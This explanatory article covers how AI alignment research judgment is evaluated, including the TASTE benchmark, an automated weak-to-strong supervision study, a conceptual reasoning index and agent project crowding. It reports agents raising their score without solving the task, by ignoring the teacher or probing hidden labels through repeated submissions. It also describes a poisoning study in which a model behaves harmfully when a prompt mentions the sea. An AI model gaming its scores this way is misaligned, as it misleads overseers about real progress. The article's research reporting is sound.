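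A fairer test of next steps would choose moments at random and try both the researcher's step and the model's. When the work consists of code and data, an examiner can copy the session at the chosen moment and have the same coding agent continue one copy from the researcher's step and the other from the model's. The examiner could then compare how much compute each copy used to solve the problem. This would give a compute multiplier for ordinary research decisions without relying on a judge to imagine what would have happened.

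## Judging proposals in AI alignment research

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to detect when they don't, rarely has a clear score like those in TasteVal. Most tests of research judgment in this field therefore rely on experts' opinions.

### Why outcome labels are scarce

Suppose a laboratory has to choose between two methods for keeping AI models honest once they are more capable than the people who check their work. It can try both on today's models, but the models it is worried about don't exist yet and may behave differently. Baig and colleagues give detecting deception as another example. A false statement counts as deception only if the model believed otherwise and meant to mislead, and both are hard to establish.

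Researchers therefore use proxies, such as how often a current model lies in a staged situation. A method can do well on a proxy and fail later, for instance if a more capable model recognises the test and behaves well only during it. Until later models exist, nobody can measure how often the method that does better on today's models also does better on later ones. If this were true for 65% of pairs of methods, a judge who predicts today's winner 90% of the time would pick the later winner only 62% of the time, assuming the two kinds of error are independent.

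Waiting to see whether a proposal works is also riskier in alignment research than in other fields. A laboratory that backs a useless optimiser loses some computing time and tries another. If a company releases a dangerous model because its safety research was wrong, it may discover the mistake only through the harm the research was supposed to prevent.

### A problem with a metric

Some alignment problems do have a clear score. In weak-to-strong supervision, researchers train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. A small model, the teacher, labelled pairs of chatbot answers according to which one people would prefer, and the agents looked for ways to train a larger model, the student,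 on these imperfect labels. Their score was the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy here is the student's accuracy after training on the correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the best accuracy is 80%, a student that gets 75% right has a PGR of 0.75.

On this scale, the agents scored 0.97 after five days, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who tuned four existing methods. The comparison favours the agents, which worked for 800 hours in total, started with the humans' code and could invent new methods. They could also submit unlimited sets of predictions and see a score for each, so some of the 0.97 probably comes from selecting lucky results.

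Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the team deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, with a single objective measure of success. The team also gave each agent a different, vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. In a run without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored somewhat under 0.7, not quite three times the human score. The team ran each version only once, but the difference suggests that a few vague directions from people helped a good deal.

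The experiment also gives some evidence about human judgment. Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The agents weren't reliable judges of untested ideas either. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents made much less progress, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. The agents did better when they could test an assumption with a small experiment and change course.

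### Whether the methods transferred

The team then tried the agents' two best methods on other tasks. The better one scored 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, about double the human result. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code.

A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system produced a gain of half a point, within the noise. Anthropic calls the method used in this trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may never have been tested at this scale. They suspect they failed to extract a strong enough signal from the larger model, and they note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

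The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On maths, one agent ignored the teacher after noticing that the most common answer to a question was usually correct. Others worked out the hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified such entries, but nobody on the team had predicted these tricks. If a problem with a carefully designed metric has this many loopholes, a rough proxy for long-term safety will probably have more.

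### Whether more ideas can replace judgment

Anthropic suggests that AI agents might compensate for weak research taste by trying a huge number of ideas. This is plausible when a program can score every idea. But when a judge has to choose among untested proposals, the judge's accuracy limits how much having more proposals can help.

Under the normal model, the project a judge ranks first out of n has an expected quality of r times the expected maximum of n random draws, measured in standard deviations above average. That maximum is about 1.54 for 10 proposals and 3.24 for 1,000. A judge with 60% pairwise accuracy (r = 0.31) who picks from 1,000 proposals would get a project 1.0 standard deviations above average, which is less than the 1.15 a judge with 77% accuracy (r = 0.75) would get from only 10.

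### Building TASTE

TASTE is a test for the part of alignment research that has no metric. Baig and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to a four-month fellowship run by Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 read them and wrote questions that might have motivated them, and the team added some of its own. This left 45 seed questions. One asks what research would help when defences against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads) score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks after deployment.
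2. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 short proposals for each question. A series of filters, which partly favoured similarity to the human proposals, kept three per question, or 135 in all.
3. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). Four of them rated each proposal and stated how confident they were.
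4. The four split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and each researcher then revised their own ratings.
5. The team kept pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

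The team checked the labels against the ratings of held-out researchers, who had rated the same proposals but belonged to the other discussion pair.

| Preferences | Agreement with held-out researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, two points apart, same question | 83% |
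| Strong confidence, after discussion, two points apart, different questions | 79% |
| Final 92 pairs | 77% |

Discussion by itself didn't raise agreement. It seems to have helped only when a researcher was strongly confident afterwards, and even then the rise from 59% to 68% could be chance, because each figure comes from about 60 or 70 comparisons. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so if the rise is real, the partners learned something from talking that wasn't in those scores.

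The recorded discussions covered 129 disagreements. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found the text confusing. Talking can fix such problems. But 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from differences in how much weight researchers gave to importance, tractability and novelty. In one case, a researcher liked a plan to check directly whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) leave detectable traces, because the plan was a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other's reasons, but neither changed their rankings.

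### How well models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. In the main version, a model read the instructions the researchers had received, then predicted which proposal a particular researcher had preferred. Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, with Kimi K3 (59%) and Grok 4.5 (58%) close behind. Opus 5 scored 51%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%.

These scores look much like guessing. They average 52%, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on 92 pairs. The ranking also depends on the instructions. When the team asked models for their own judgment instead of a prediction, Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, a much smaller and older model, both rose to 62%.

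The best evidence that Fable 5 has some skill is that it improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. It also improved by twelve points, from 46% to 58%, when it scored one proposal at a time. But no other model improved in both versions of the test, and twelve points is only about eleven more pairs judged correctly.

The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is also uncertain. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs that include none of them, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%. This shrinks the gap from 17 points to 8, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few pairs.

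Baig and colleagues published scores for models released up to July 2026. These don't include Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5, all of which beat the best human expert on TasteVal. But Opus 5 also beat that expert and still scored close to chance on TASTE, so skill at choosing experiments that raise a known score may not carry over to judging safety proposals.

### Position bias and the seed question

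Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by 4 to 25 percentage points on average, so the team showed each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. If a model gives a proposal a 70% chance of being preferred when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 55%, which counts as choosing that proposal. This cancels out any consistent bias toward the first position, and guessing still scores 50%. Even with this averaging, models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.46), perhaps because position has more effect when a model has no clear preference between the proposals.

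The models also gave too much weight to the seed question. Their instructions were to judge each proposal on its merits, since all of them answered their question well enough. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 scored 31% when it could see the question and 47% when it couldn't. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models by 17 points on average. Another model read the explanations for these pairs and judged that 42% of the decisions depended mainly on how well the proposals answered the question, compared with 5% for pairs with different questions.

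Hiding the question in every pair wouldn't solve the problem. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 scored 69% with the questions visible and 61% without them, so the questions may provide useful context in those pairs.

A crude rule based on novelty might match the researchers' labels better than any of the models did. The team had five models rate which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' preferences correlated strongly with their own ratings of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but the researchers' labels correlated only weakly with those ratings (0.07 to 0.23). The labels correlated better with the models' ratings of novelty (0.36 to 0.51), which had little to do with the models' preferences. If the novelty ratings follow a bell curve, always picking the proposal that Opus 4.8 rated as more novel would match about 72% of the labels.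 This rule comes from looking at the labels, so it might do worse on new pairs. Still, the result suggests that the models' novelty ratings capture a quality that the researchers value but the models hardly use when choosing.

Examples didn't reliably teach the models what the researchers valued. When the models could also read other ratings by the researchers, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The explanations showed models picking up on the researchers' rating habits, such as one researcher's tendency to give threes, rather than on reasons a project might be worthwhile.

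### Objections to TASTE

The labels are preferences, and three researchers supplied 79 of the 92, so any blind spot those three share would strongly affect the scores. Measuring outcomes instead would require carrying out the proposals. At the fellowship's scale of two people for four months, 50 proposals would take about 33 person-years. The results would show which projects produced useful findings now, but not which ones will make later AI systems safer.

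Experts' preferences may not even carry over to another group of experts. In December 2025, the team generated 40 proposals with an earlier system and entered its two favorites in a real selection round for the fellowship. The selectors didn't know a model had written them. One was to test whether changes in format, such as breaking a question into parts, make a model's written reasoning reflect more accurately how it reaches its answers. That proposal came last, and the other came 37th out of 74.

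The 77% is also high partly because the filters keep the easy cases. Researchers were strongly confident in only about a fifth of their preferences. Across all preferences, two researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance, which is even worse than the low agreement in peer review. Funders usually have to choose between candidates that are closer than the ones the filters keep. Baig and colleagues chose clear cases deliberately, because the right answer is unclear when experts disagree.

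Critics have also pointed out that only the researchers discussed the proposals, which they did in pairs. The benchmark's creators reply that a capable reasoning model should gain more from extra thinking than from imitating a discussion between two people. They accept that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

Before discussion, strongly confident preferences with a two-point gap matched those of held-out researchers only 59% of the time for proposals with different questions, and 46% for proposals with the same question. Fable 5's 60% is close to those figures. The comparison isn't exact, because the pairs differ and the labels before discussion were noisier, but the results don't show that Fable 5 is a worse judge than a researcher working alone.

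The researchers spent only about six minutes reading and rating each proposal and four more discussing it. Fable 5 wrote a few thousand tokens of reasoning at most and couldn't search the literature. People choosing a four-month project would normally check the literature first, and 9% of the disagreements arose because one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. Baig and colleagues recommend that future tests give researchers proposals in their narrower areas of expertise, which would help with gaps in knowledge but not with the lack of time.

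Another worry is that training models to do well on such tests could also improve their judgment in capabilities research. The TASTE paper replies that developers will probably improve that judgment anyway, because tests with clear metrics are easier to build. It predicts that TASTE will help safety research more, but admits that nobody knows how far judgment learned in one field carries over to another.

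### Completing safety papers

Finished papers can provide a label that doesn't depend on ratings. In one test of experiment choice, seven models read only the main finding of each of four alignment papers from 2026. They then proposed the follow-up experiments that the full paper would need to convince a sceptical reader. Another model counted how many of the follow-up experiments in the full papers the proposals matched.

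The results varied more between papers than between models. With 64 proposals per attempt, the models together found all eight hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another. Fable 5 found slightly fewer than the older Sonnet 4.6 on all four papers, though the differences could be chance. On the paper where the models together found all eight, Fable 5 averaged 4.2 with 64 proposals and only 0.2 with four. A laboratory that ran only four experiments, all proposed by Fable 5, would therefore have run almost none of those the authors chose.

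In the hardest paper, researchers trained a model on harmless recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes. The model then seemed safe in ordinary tests but gave harmful answers when a prompt mentioned the sea. Five of the seven hidden experiments concerned inoculation prompting, in which developers openly request bad behaviour during training so that the model doesn't learn to behave badly in general. No model connected the paper to inoculation prompting. One model instead proposed a sensible experiment, making the fish recipes safe and the others poisonous to see whether the effect depended on fish, but the proposal received no credit.

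The test therefore measures agreement with one team's choices, as do the comparisons between AI proposals and later papers. It covers only four papers, too few to show which model plans best, but it suggests that models find obvious checks more easily than links to other lines of research.

### Judging arguments instead of projects

Much alignment work consists of arguments that nobody can test directly, such as whether a proposed safety method would still work on a system that understands it. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, measure how well models handle such arguments. Their index combines three tests:

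- For 60% of the index, models rate 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and the score depends on how closely they match expert ratings.
- For 20%, models give probabilities or preferences that should be logically consistent. For example, a model shouldn't consider "A and B" more likely than A alone.
- For the last 20%, models answer 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, mostly on cases where someone can predict the model's choices or where it interacts with copies of itself.

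Guessing would score 0. Because the expert ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would get about 85 on the first test. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

The consistency test needs no expert labels, which is an advantage in this field, but a model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. The largest part of the index still depends on expert opinion, and Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments.

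Opus 5 led this index but scored 51% in the main version of TASTE. TASTE's small size could explain part of the contrast. The tasks also differ, because a model can recognise a bad argument without knowing which of two reasonable projects would teach researchers more. Cooper and colleagues cite a report by the evaluation group METR that found a similar divide in agents' work. In METR's view, agents had much worse judgment than human experts but were exceptionally strong on problems where they could try many approaches and check progress easily.

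### When many agents choose at once

All these tests score a choice as though only one researcher were choosing. But a project is worth less if somebody else is already doing it, and copies of the same model tend to choose the same projects. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports that when 120 AI agents each chose an AI safety project, their choices were as crowded as if each agent had picked at random from about 60 equally likely projects. Picking that way, 120 agents would cover about 52 different projects and leave the rest of the field untouched.

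Fantl's group, Averroes Labs, then had the agents choose partly by chance. An agent divides the field into five to ten options and weights each by how much promising work it contains. It draws one option with a random number generator and repeats the process within that option until it reaches a single project. The choices were then as spread out as random picks from about 890 equally likely projects, where 120 agents would cover about 112 different ones. Listing the options and then picking a favourite didn't clearly increase the spread, so the increase came from the random draw.

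A group might gain if some of its members choose projects they consider second best. Suppose ten agents agree that one project is worth 10 and nine others are worth 7 each, and that repeating a project adds nothing. If every agent chooses the best project, the group produces 10. If each picks one of the ten at random, each project has a 65% chance of being chosen at least once, and the group produces about 48 on average. If the agents coordinated so that each took a different project, they would produce 73.

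The gain is smaller in practice, because repeating a project can be a useful check on the first result. It also depends on how much worse the other projects are. If they were worth 0.1 each, random choice would produce about 7, less than the 10 from sending everyone to the favourite. Fantl acknowledges that his group couldn't measure what agents lose by giving up their first choice. The draw still requires judgment, since an agent with poor judgment will assign the wrong weights.

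A pairwise test like TASTE can't detect crowding. A model that always picked the better proposal would score 100%, yet 120 copies of it choosing from the same list would all start the same project.
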